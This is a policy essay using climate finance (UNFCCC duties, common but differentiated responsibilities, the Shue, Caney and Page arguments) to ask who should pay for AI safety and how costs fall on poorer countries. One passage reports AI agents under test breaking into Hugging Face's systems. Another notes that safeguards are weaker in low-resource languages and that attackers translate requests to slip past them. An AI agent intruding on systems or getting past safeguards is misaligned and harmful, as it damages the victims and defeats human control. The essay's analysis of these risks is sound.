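# Who should pay for AI safety? Climate finance as a precedent for sharing costs between rich and poor countries

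## What did rich countries promise on climate finance, and why is it raised about AI?

Climate finance is money that developed countries provide or mobilise to help developing countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions and adapt to climate change. In 1992, rich countries accepted a treaty duty to pay it, and they have argued with recipient countries ever since about who owes it, how much they owe, and what counts as paying. A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence (AI). A few countries and companies build the most capable AI systems, but those systems affect the rest of the world too. Somebody has to pay to test them, defend against their misuse and repair the damage when they fail. Several people who work on AI governance think the experience with climate finance is relevant to deciding who should pay.

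### The bargain of 1992

The duty is set out in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments agreed in New York in May 1992 and which came into force in March 1994. Almost every state has since joined. According to the convention's opening (United Nations, 1992), developed countries had produced the largest share of past and present emissions, emissions per person in developing countries were still fairly low, and the developing countries' share would rise as they grew.

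The parties drew a principle from that history and put it in Article 3.1. Countries are to protect the climate in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. All states therefore share responsibility for the problem, but they owe different amounts. A country may owe more because it did more to cause the problem or because it is better able to pay. In 1992 these two reasons applied to much the same countries, so the drafters did not have to rank them.

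The duty to pay is in Article 4.3, not Article 3.1, and it has two parts. Rich countries must cover the "agreed full costs" of developing countries' reporting to the convention, and the "agreed full incremental costs" of their measures to deal with climate change. An incremental cost is the extra amount a country spends by choosing the cleaner option. Suppose a country planned to build a coal plant for $400 million but instead builds a wind farm with the same output for $500 million (invented figures). The incremental cost is $100 million, and the country pays the other $400 million itself.

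"Agreed" means that a developing country must agree on a measure with the international body that handles the money before its costs are covered. The money must also be "new and additional", meaning on top of other funding, but governments have never agreed on which other funding that is.

In Article 4.4, the rich countries also promised to help particularly vulnerable countries with the costs of adaptation, though the word "full" does not appear this time. In Article 4.7, all parties accepted that how far developing countries meet their own commitments will depend on whether they receive the finance and technology.

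The treaty doesn't define "developed" or "developing" countries, but instead lists countries by name in its annexes. According to the convention secretariat's *Parties & Observers* (UNFCCC), Annex I contains the countries that in 1992 belonged to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, plus Russia and other former communist states then moving to market economies. Annex II contains only the OECD members, and only they have to pay. Fortune (2024) put the number of payers at 23 countries and the European Union. Nearly all other countries count as developing, including China, South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia.

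Annex II has no income test, so a country that grows rich does not join the list automatically. The only change to Annex II noted in the published text is the removal of Turkey in 2002. Anyone who drafts an AI version of Article 4.3 will face the same choice between a list of named countries, which is easy to agree on but becomes outdated, and a test that adds or removes countries as their circumstances change.

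### From a duty to a number

The 1992 treaty set no amount for climate finance. The first large figure came at the Copenhagen conference in December 2009. In UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), developed countries promised close to $30 billion of "new and additional resources" for 2010 to 2012. They also committed to a goal of "mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020, on the condition that developing countries take meaningful action on emissions and report on it openly. The money would come from public and private sources. Mobilizing money is a looser commitment than providing it, since private investment can count if public funds helped to bring it about.

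Some developing countries objected to the way a smaller group had negotiated the accord, and the full conference merely "took note" of it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). Governments formally agreed to the $100 billion goal a year later in Cancún.

The Paris Agreement followed in 2015. Under Article 9 (UNFCCC, 2015), developed countries "shall provide" finance in continuation of their existing obligations, while other countries are encouraged to do so voluntarily. The article does not use the words "new and additional". Its nearest equivalent is that mobilised finance should be "a progression beyond previous efforts". In the accompanying decision, developed countries said they "intend to continue" the $100 billion goal through 2025, and governments agreed to set a new goal, at least as high, before 2025.

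Governments agreed on a new climate finance goal in Baku in November 2024. Their decision, UNFCCC's *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (2024), sets the goal at at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". It also includes a much vaguer call on "all actors" to reach $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. Developing countries may contribute voluntarily without changing their status. In the same decision, governments noted that developing countries had costed their own needs at $455–584 billion a year up to 2030. Bomzan and Raman (2024), in *Weak finance mobilisation goal of USD 300 billion per year by 2035*, called the result "a far cry" from those needs. They were writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries in these talks.

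Across the four texts, the sums grew while the wording weakened, from "shall provide" to "commit to a goal of mobilizing", then "intend to continue", then "taking the lead". The original duty in Article 4.3 still stands, and Article 9 repeats its core. But the binding articles contain no number. The numbers are all in goals that developed countries hold collectively, so no single country is in breach when the total falls short. According to OECD figures reported by the American think tank C2ES (2025), developed countries met the $100 billion goal in 2022, two years late. Countries that want a dependable sum for AI safety would need the binding text to include an amount and a way of dividing it from the start, which nobody has achieved for climate in more than thirty years of trying.

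### Frontier AI, safety and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" distinguishes them from systems built for one job, such as reading X-rays: the same model can write software, answer legal questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The label moves, so that a model on the frontier this year may be ordinary next year. What has moved much less is where these models come from. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, reported that 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China. Use is lopsided too. An analysis by the think tank RAND, cited by Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, gave American models about 93% of visits to the main language-model sites in August 2025 and Chinese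 models about 6%. (Website visits leave out models that people download and run themselves, where the Chinese share may well be larger.)

AI safety is the work of preventing, testing for, monitoring and responding to harm from AI. The harms range from fraud with faked voices to the loss of control over a very capable system. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) starts from the worry that ever larger models could pursue goals at odds with human values and do damage on a global scale. The "apparent bystanders" are the countries of the Global South, which such damage would also reach. The costs of safety include testers' salaries, monitoring equipment and benefits given up, as when a health service waits a year for a useful model to pass its tests. Access to AI is a separate matter, because money that buys a poor country computing time or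 training courses may be well spent without making anyone safer.

Compute governance means tracking or limiting the chips and computing centres that developers use to train and run powerful models. Chips are easier to control than software, which can be copied in seconds, because training a frontier model takes large buildings full of specialised chips from very few suppliers. LaForge put the American firm Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at up to 95% in 2024. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report whose writing group came largely from Chinese institutions, lists export controls among the factors that limit cooperation. It still calls for countries to manage chips and computing power jointly to reduce misuse at the source, so the disagreement is over who sets the limits and who goes without chips.

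A host country has the headquarters of frontier AI developers or the computing centres that train their models. The United States has both. A company may train its model in a centre abroad, in which case one country has legal authority over the company and another has the machines. A non-host country, such as the Maldives, has neither headquarters nor computing centres of this kind. Fortune (2025), reporting on a UN study, named the Maldives among the places that lack the skills, reliable power and other resources to make use of AI's computing potential.

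The countries that host frontier AI developers are not always the ones classed as developed under the climate treaty. China is a leading host of frontier AI, but under the treaty it is a developing country with no duty to pay. New Zealand has no frontier developer but is on the treaty's 1992 list of countries that must pay. Copying that list into an AI agreement would therefore require New Zealand to pay and exempt China.

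### Who made the comparison

Wendy Hall drew the comparison with climate change in September 2024. Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, sat on the UN Secretary-General's 39-member advisory body on AI, which had just recommended a global fund for AI. She told The Guardian that without such a fund "we risk going down the same route as we did with climate change", a remark also reported by PetaPixel's *United Nations Wants AI to be Handled With Same Urgency* (2024) and other outlets. According to *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*, she complained that developed nations had dealt with climate change but left the global south unable to do so.

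The advisory body's members also wrote that leaving AI's governance to a few developers, "or countries that host them", would be deeply unfair. In *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*, published in The Strategist, the body's co-chairs supported this with a sample of major AI governance efforts outside the UN. Seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none.

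Hall's fund, however, was for access to models, computing power and training. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body's final report, lists the fund under "Common benefits" in its contents. It is reasonable to question whether her warning also applies to safety, since a country can want help with using AI but have no interest in paying to inspect it. The fund is still a proposal. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, named a target of $3 billion for it in February 2026.

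Others have drawn on different parts of the climate regime. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) argued for reviving the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities well before Hall spoke, but applied it to AI's carbon footprint rather than its dangers. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests an AI centre modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network to help developing countries build skills and obtain technology. The World Internet Conference's contributors, including Hall, cite the principle as a model for dividing duties between states, and the Global Environment Facility, the fund that first handled money under the 1992 convention, as a model for financing AI development.

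The bluntest claim came in July 2026, on the eve of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, when two networks of civil society groups from developing countries called for "common but differentiated responsibilities" to guide international cooperation on AI. According to Lean, they base this partly on what the South already contributes, such as badly paid labour to train models, and minerals, land, energy and water for the infrastructure. They borrow the phrase from the climate debate but use it to argue about who has contributed and who has gained, rather than who did the damage.

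None of these statements comes from a government that would have to pay, so they are limited evidence of what states might accept.

Outright rejections of the comparison are harder to find than endorsements, perhaps because the people with most reason to reject it have not yet had to answer it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closest, but it says climate change offers "both cautionary lessons and potential models". It suggests that AI may need new institutions because AI moves faster than climate change, involves a wider variety of actors and brings more immediate competitive stakes. Its preferred example of success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The science was clear, financial help made joining attractive to developing countries, and substitutes for the chemicals existed, though AI probably has no equivalent.

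### Three uses of a precedent

People who cite climate finance in the AI debate are doing at least three different things with it, often in the same breath.

Some groups, including the civil society networks, cite climate finance to show what rich countries owe. They argue that states accepted in 1992 that a shared problem can create unequal duties, so to be consistent they must accept the same about AI. The argument depends on whether the two cases are alike in the ways that created the duty, such as who caused the harm and who can afford to act. It doesn't depend on whether the money was ever paid, because failing to pay a debt doesn't cancel it.

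Others cite climate finance as an example of what works, as in the proposals for UNCTAD's technology centre and the World Internet Conference's fund. The case for these proposals depends on evidence that the climate institution did its job and some reason to think a similar one would work for AI, whether or not rich countries owe a debt. Non-payment therefore counts heavily against using climate finance as a model.

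Hall cites climate finance as an example of what to avoid. Its bad record is useful for that purpose if someone can identify which decision caused the bad result. One diagnosis is that the fund was set up too late. Another is that a number was announced before the terms were defined. An AI fund that corrected only the first mistake could still repeat the second.

If rich countries missed the $100 billion target and disputed the accounting, that supports using climate finance as a warning and weakens the case for copying the arrangement, but it does not affect whether a debt exists. The question about AI therefore has three parts: whether host countries owe non-host countries a share of the costs of AI safety, which climate arrangements would deliver the money if they do, and which mistakes the text of a new agreement would have to rule out.

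## What does AI safety cost, and who pays now?

When governments met in Baku in 2024, developing countries could compare the climate finance on offer with an estimate of what they needed. No such estimate exists for AI safety. Developers, governments, users and victims all bear some of the expense, but only governments routinely publish budgets.

The costs are of five kinds. Companies do safety work on their own models, and some governments run institutes that test those models from outside. Every country also has to protect itself, with cyber defence, teams that respond to incidents, and tests of how AI behaves in local languages. People lose benefits when a developer holds back a model as too dangerous. And some harm happens anyway. (Monitoring chips across borders, or slowing development by agreement, would add further costs.)

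Whoever spends money on AI safety may not bear the full cost. A developer, for example, can raise its prices to cover its safety spending, so that a customer in Nairobi pays part of it.

### Safety work inside companies

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, published its first report. According to a summary of the report by UN News (2026), the companies that develop AI also carry out many of the safety assessments.

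There is no reliable public total for what AI companies spend on safety, and one would be hard to calculate because safety work overlaps with ordinary product development. An engineer who trains a model to refuse to help build a bomb is doing safety work. One who trains it to follow instructions reliably is making it safer, but also easier to sell. A company that wanted to report a large total could count both salaries, while a critic could insist on counting only the first.

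Revenue is easier to find. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). So investors now fund a large part of OpenAI's work, including safety. If the company is to turn a profit, its customers, wherever they live, will have to cover these costs instead.

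Rich countries count the private investment they mobilise towards the climate finance goal, and a host government under pressure to pay for AI safety could similarly point to what its companies already spend on it. An AI agreement would have to settle whether that spending counts, and nobody could check the amount without published figures.

### Public testing institutes

Firm numbers exist for government testing institutes, at least in the United States and Britain. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was formerly called the AI Safety Institute and is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and FedScoop reported that it received the same amount in each of the previous two years.

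*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to congressional appropriators, gives the nearest American figure for government research on AI more broadly. It puts all of NIST's AI research and measurement work at $55 million, including CAISI's $10 million. Not all AI measurement is about safety, so the amount for safety research is presumably smaller.

Gates and Szakal (2026) report in *NIST Budget Update* that the Trump administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding to $28 million, as part of a plan that would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The think tank IFP considers even the higher figure far too low, and estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's own AI plan. IFP is campaigning for a bigger centre, but it built the estimate up from staff numbers,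 salaries and computing costs, and published its method.

Britain spends more on its AI Security Institute, although its economy is much smaller. The science department, DSIT (2025), set out a flat budget to 2030, enough to maintain current operations. The finance ministry, HM Treasury, announced a large top-up a year later in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Institute | Amount | Period | Status | Source |
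|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | up to $10m | fiscal 2026 | appropriated | Roll Call |
| CAISI (US) | $28m | fiscal 2027 | requested | Gates and Szakal |
| CAISI (US) | $20m a year | fiscal 2027–2032 | in a bill that a House committee has approved | Roll Call |
| CAISI (US) | $84m a year | none given | think tank's estimate of need | IFP |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66m | 2025/26 | budgeted | DSIT |
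| AI Security Institute (UK) | £60m a year | 2026/27–2029/30 | planned in 2025 | DSIT |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £120m extra | none given | announced in October 2026 | HM Treasury |

*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, converts the British top-up to $161 million. If the top-up covers the same four years as the existing plan, the institute will have about £90 million a year, or roughly $120 million. If the government spends it faster, the yearly figure will be higher at first and then drop.

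These sums are small compared with the developers' revenue. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue averages about $109 million a day, so the company takes in the equivalent of CAISI's annual appropriation in a little over two hours, and of the $84 million that IFP recommends in less than a day. This revenue is not spare cash, since OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of money in the industry is not what keeps public testing small.

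Nobody knows the right amount to spend on AI safety. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the CAISI bill, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and told colleagues that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs. That uncertainty would also complicate negotiations over an international sum.

Taxpayers in the two countries pay these costs. Whether other countries benefit depends on what the institutes look for and what they share. The American request lists the global adoption of American AI among CAISI's purposes, along with the analysis of Chinese models and work on cyber, chemical and biological threats. Some of this would help a health ministry in Zambia, but some plainly serves American firms. If the United States offered CAISI's budget as its contribution to global AI safety, other governments would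 have good reason to ask how the money is divided among these purposes.

Budgets for institutes elsewhere are harder to find, and there is no agreed world total.

### National protection and the language gap

Even a country with a strong testing institute has to spend more on protecting itself. When the British government announced extra money for its institute, the same package included £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence, £70 million for a centre to find weak points in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £165 million for biosecurity. The total, £295 million, is about two and a half times the institute's extra money. It would be wrong to attribute all of it to frontier AI, since Britain would want to detect dangerous pathogens anyway. How much of it is an AI safety cost depends on what Britain would have spent otherwise, which we can only guess.

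The cost of AI safety in low-income countries looks small because they have far less protection to pay for. In November 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. There are roughly two dozen low-income countries, so most of them probably have no team. Gill also said that many countries cannot test AI models built by others, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In its summary of the UN panel's July report, The Next Web (2026) wrote that poorer nations risk being unable to inspect or audit systems they increasingly depend on.

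A government spends nothing on a response team it doesn't have, but costs come later, when a bank or a hospital has to recover from an attack without help. Any formula based on what countries now spend on protection would therefore treat the worst-defended countries as having the smallest costs. Climate negotiators know this problem from adaptation, where a village that needs a sea wall but cannot afford one has no spending to count.

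The cost of testing in local languages falls outside host countries almost by definition. The UN panel took up this testing in a brief on capacity-building, which it released on 22 November 2026, the day before an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. According to the UN's summary, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. People can also get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. A report from the summit, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), gives the range of languages as "from African languages to Caribbean creoles".

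So a country can import a model that passed its safety tests in English and get weaker protections for its own population. The developer has little commercial reason to fix this for a language with few paying customers. UNIN notes that a country can use test sets developed with native speakers to check how a model performs in its own languages. But somebody has to hire the speakers, write the questions and repeat the exercise for each new model. In the terms of the 1992 convention, the expense of making a system as safe in Kinyarwanda as in English is an incremental cost. It may be the easiest AI safety cost to estimate, because one could count the speakers hired and the hours they work, though a published figure is hard to find.

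Host countries have a selfish reason to help pay, because an attacker in Ohio can translate a dangerous request into a language where the safeguards are weak, then translate the answer back.

The brief mainly argues, however, that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. They can use existing systems, adapt open models (which anyone can download and run), or build narrower tools of their own. Task-specific systems have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) adds that the panel sees data and its governance as the layer that countries can reuse most, and the one where investment is now scarcest. A country can adapt an open language model at modest cost with rented computing power and well-chosen local data.

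According to Xinhua, countries that take this route can avoid many AI risks. That is probably right for risks that come from a country's own use of AI. A ministry that runs a small crop-disease model has less to worry about than one that lets an autonomous agent run its payroll. But a country that spends its whole AI budget on useful applications will be no better prepared for an attack that someone else mounts with a frontier model. Open models also shift work onto the user. A ministry that downloads a model has to watch for misuse and fix faults itself, whereas a developer can do both when it runs the model on its own servers.

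### Models held back for safety

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was unusually good at hacking. Instead, the company gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to organisations it chose, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was less sure how much better the model was at finding them.

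A full breakdown of which countries' defenders got access is hard to find, and the best evidence on who was left out concerns the United States itself. IFP reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends American critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks after the release. American bank chiefs did at least get a hurried meeting with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. If access was this uneven for Anthropic's home government, ministries in Bangladesh or Zambia probably did no better.

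Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release, which gives the country access to developers that most countries lack. Britain's planned biosecurity lab will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits cost a developer less than their face value, but these are nominally worth more than three years of the institute's planned core budget. Developers may have good reasons to work with a government that employs experts and can tell them something useful, but this means a country needs some capacity before anyone offers it more.

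It is harder to estimate how much the restriction hurt countries without access. Their banks could not use Mythos to search their own systems for flaws, but criminals could not use it either. When an organisation with access fixed a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installed the update was safer, whichever country they were in. Software used in only one country, such as a tax authority's home-built database, was less likely to be fixed this way, because outsiders had little reason to check it. A country with no response team might well have gained more from attackers not having the model than it lost by not having it itself.

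The restriction also eased quite soon. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). General users waited about two months for a model of that class, and still don't get its full ability on every request. In the meantime, Anthropic gave up sales and would-be users went without the benefits of using the model. There is no credible estimate of either loss.

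For cost-sharing, who made the decision matters more than the size of the episode. One company set the terms on which other countries' defenders could use a security tool, and none of those countries had a right to ask for it. An agreement could give national response teams that right at little financial cost, though each extra user would raise the chance of a leak.

### Harm that still occurs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the case in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) and concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control such agents, and that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders.

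The panel said that a severe loss of control could happen but did not predict one, and this breach was at one technology company with skilled staff. But the victim of such a breach pays first for investigators, repairs and lost business, and recovers the money later if a court or an insurer allows it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has said that a developer whose agent hacked a Barbadian bank should have to pay.

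There is no total for harm from AI, and it would be hard to compile one. Fraud victims often don't know whether the voice on the phone was synthetic, and a country without a response team may never learn how an intruder got in. The panel's July report found that developing countries are disproportionately exposed to misuse because they have limited means to reduce the damage, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Greater vulnerability doesn't necessarily mean greater losses, since a country where few people bank online may be badly defended and still lose less money than Germany.

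### Dearer phones are a cost of growth

The best-documented cost of AI for people in poorer countries is more expensive phones, which is not a safety cost. AI data centres and phones both use memory chips, and supply agreements and orders for AI now take about half of available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC (reported in Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

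That is a fall of two-thirds in two years. Some of the missing phones will be sold at $220 instead, so this does not mean that 353 million people will go without. Still, many people first get online with a cheap phone, and Secretary-General Guterres said in a speech in July that a third of humanity remains offline (reported in Karim, 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). A buyer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot will pay more for a phone because companies elsewhere are building data centres.

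This is a cost of AI growth, not of AI safety. It would be just as large if every model were perfectly safe, and building data centres more slowly would reduce it. Governments could reasonably discuss compensation for it in trade or development talks, but adding it to a claim for safety costs would make that claim larger and easier to dismiss, because a host country could reject the whole claim by pointing to the part that doesn't belong.

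### Who gets the benefits

The gains from AI are very unevenly spread. According to Global Issues' report on the panel's July findings, a few countries hold most of the world's AI development and computing capacity, and people in the Global South have less access to AI and use it less. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Guterres said in Shanghai that private investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI "while many developing countries receive just a trickle". Gill said in a United Nations statement when the panel's report came out that "the benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

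The location of computing centres doesn't reliably show who gains, though. A hospital in Accra can rent computing power in Ireland, while an Irish village next to a data centre may notice mainly the demand for electricity. Revenue is a better guide to who captures the commercial gains, and the leading American developers' revenue goes to American companies. But the gains to host countries as a whole are less certain than the sales figures suggest. In its November brief, the panel called the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models uncertain.

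Poorer countries do get some benefits from AI. Karim reported that AI monitoring of fisheries has helped Kiribati recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing, or roughly $15 per resident. Tonga is introducing AI tools so that people can deal with the government in their own language. UN officials picked out these small cases as successes, so they show that benefits are possible but not how common they are.

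Free and cheap access probably reaches far more people. Anyone with an internet connection can use basic versions of several leading chatbots for free, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model. While OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in, its investors are in effect subsidising its users, including some in poorer countries such as Nigeria and Pakistan. No agreement requires the company to continue this, and it can end the access, add advertising or raise the price, so governments can't plan on it as they could on a treaty payment.

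A host country could fairly ask for this benefit to count toward what it owes. But it would have to discount the benefit for quality, because a student who asks a question in Yoruba may get a worse answer and weaker protection than one who asks in English.

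## On what grounds would a country owe a share?

The free access that host countries provide can count toward what they owe only if they owe something. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about why one country should pay more than another for climate change. Most of their answers give one of three reasons: the country caused the problem, it gained from the activity that caused it, or it can afford to pay.

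For climate change, the three reasons apply to much the same countries, since those that burned the most coal and oil also grew rich from it. The American philosopher Shue (1999) argued from this kind of overlap in *Global environment and international inequality*. He set out three principles of fairness with different foundations and concluded that all of them put the initial costs on wealthy industrialised states.

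A country's responsibility for the risk and its ability to pay differ more often with AI than with climate change. China hosts several frontier developers but is still much poorer per person than New Zealand, which has none. The drafters of an AI agreement will therefore probably have to choose which of the two to base countries' shares on.

### Those who caused the problem

Shue starts from a rule that parents everywhere teach their children, that they should clean up their own mess. If a country has gained by imposing costs on others without their consent, those others may demand that it later carry extra burdens at least as large as the unfair advantage it took.

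Shue distinguishes responsibility from punishment to answer the objection that a factory owner in 1850 could not have known what carbon dioxide would do. He argues that it would be unfair to punish the owner with double damages, but that people commonly have to put right harm they could not foresee.

In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, the political theorist Caney (2010) thinks it is too harsh to make people pay for all the harm they caused unknowingly. Suppose you stepped on a certain spot and hurt someone on the other side of the world, with no way of knowing you would. It seems unfair to make you pay for all the harm, but you have much less reason to complain if you also profited from the step. Caney therefore holds people who did not know liable only up to the amount they gained. He doesn't need this limit for recent emissions, because people were no longer ignorant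 of the harm by about 1990.

A harder objection is that many of the emitters are dead. Caney notes that about half of all the carbon released since 1751 came after the mid-1970s, but the objection still applies to the other half. Shue replies that the generations of a rich society are connected. A baby born in Belgium in 1975 got a better hospital, better schools and a longer life than one born that year in Bangladesh, in large part because of earlier industry. Others propose counting only emissions since 1990. Page (2011), in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, objects that this leaves nobody responsible for more than 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

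Neither objection protects AI developers much. A company that holds back a model for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, can't later claim that nobody could have known about the risks. The UN's scientific panel has also put warnings about loss of control on record. The objection that past emitters are dead doesn't yet apply to AI, because the leading developers are still in business.

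A country's contribution to AI risk is hard to measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from and stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so one can add up each country's emissions and compare the totals. AI risk has no equivalent unit. Of two computing centres with identical chips, one may be forecasting the weather while the other trains a model that finds software flaws. Developers can also make a model safer without using less computing power, and a thief who steals a finished model needs very little computing power to use it. Computing power is therefore a weak indicator of danger. It can be a reason to inspect a computing centre, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much a country should pay.

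Caney considers a milder version of this problem for climate, where scientists could only give wide ranges for sea-level rise and other harms. He replies that a principle can be right even if it is hard to apply, and that anyone who wants to prevent harm has to find out what causes it, whoever pays. Both points hold for AI, but climate negotiators can at least use a table of emissions, and AI has no equivalent.

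Much of the possible harm from AI also lies in the future, and a sceptical government could refuse to pay for a disaster that may never happen. Page's account of climate costs offers a reply, because it includes payments for exposure to risk as well as for harm already done. A country that hires a cyber-defence team because hacking has become easier is spending money now, even if no serious attack ever comes. That country could claim a share of the expense without proving anything about superintelligence.

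Under this principle, it may be easier to prove responsibility for a single AI incident than for a single storm. Page says nobody can trace a particular storm or flood to one state's emissions, because greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere. By contrast, investigators established whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. However, a country's share of the total may be harder to work out for AI than for climate.

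### Those who benefited

Page defends a second reason for paying, which applies even when the people who did the damage are dead or did not know they were causing it. He compares rich countries today to people who receive interest on stolen property but did not steal it themselves. They have no right to keep the interest while the victims go without. Their duty ends when they have put the wrong right or the benefits have run out.

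One objection is that some countries that gained from industrialisation are still poor or have lost what they gained. Page accepts this and would let a state stop paying before it becomes unable to meet its people's basic needs. Another objection is that developing countries gained too, for example from medicines that rich countries invented. Shue answers that poor countries have mostly paid for what they received, and that many went into debt to do it.

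The hardest objection for Page to answer is that nobody can separate the wealth that came from fossil fuels from other wealth. He concedes that the principle can work only as part of a larger scheme. As a rough substitute for a measure of fossil-fuel wealth, he uses the value of a region's buildings, machines and other produced assets, which in 1994 came to about $62,000 per person in North America and $4,000 in South Asia.

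Some of that separation is easier for AI. OpenAI sells little except AI, so its total revenue is roughly its AI revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If countries paid by commercial benefit, China would owe far less than the United States.

A company can earn revenue without benefiting, though. OpenAI's losses last quarter exceeded its revenue. Under Caney's limit, no one pays more than they gained, so the company might owe nothing, even though its staff and early investors have done very well. Shue's reply about medicines is also weaker when millions of people in poorer countries use chatbots for free.

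A deeper difficulty is that Page's argument depends on a past injustice, and selling a useful program is not unjust. If AI companies have wronged anyone, they have done so by leaving other people to bear risks that the companies created. But that is a claim about who caused the problem, so the second reason gives little support to anyone who rejects the first.

### Those who can afford it

Shue's next principle is that when several parties must contribute to a common project, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He gives the example of three people with $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, in a place where nobody can survive on less than $750. If each pays a third of their income, the richest still has $6,000, but the poorest is left with $600, which is too little to survive on.

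Caney argues that a rich country should pay even for a problem that was not its fault, because someone blameless will bear the burden in any case. If the rich do not pay, either the poor pay or nobody acts and future victims suffer the harm. Of these groups, the rich have the least reason to complain.

Page objects that ability to pay ignores how countries behaved. Between 1900 and 2004, Germany emitted about 74 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and Australia about 12 billion. Germany's total was still about 50% higher per resident. Yet Australians had slightly higher incomes, so a rule based on income alone would charge each of them more. Caney answers that those whose wealth came from dirty development should pay more. Page is not satisfied, because Caney never explains why causing the problem should come first and ability to pay should apply only to what that leaves uncovered.

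This principle is the easiest to apply to AI, because every government already publishes national income and nobody has to measure risk. But it would treat a country that tests models thoroughly the same as an equally rich one that tests nothing, so Page's objection applies to AI as well.

A bigger problem with applying Shue's principle to AI is that it covers parties "all of whom are bound to contribute to some common endeavour". The 1992 treaty created such an endeavour for climate, but no treaty has done so for AI safety. Governments that have agreed to share a bill can divide it by ability to pay, but that principle gives New Zealand no reason to spend money on AI safety rather than on malaria.

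Shue's remaining principle is a guaranteed minimum. People who lack the essentials should not have to make sacrifices for a project that matters mainly to the rich. He compares demanding such sacrifices to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help fix your roof, without offering him a meal. If host countries want Malawi to report AI incidents or keep track of chips, they should cover Malawi's costs, which would be fairly low. This may be the easiest claim in the debate to defend, since it requires no theory about who caused the risk.

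### States or companies?

Philosophers mostly apply these principles to states. Page justifies this by arguing that a state can be held responsible for what people and companies do within its borders. One argument for charging AI companies instead of states is that the companies make the decisions, collect the revenue and own the machines.

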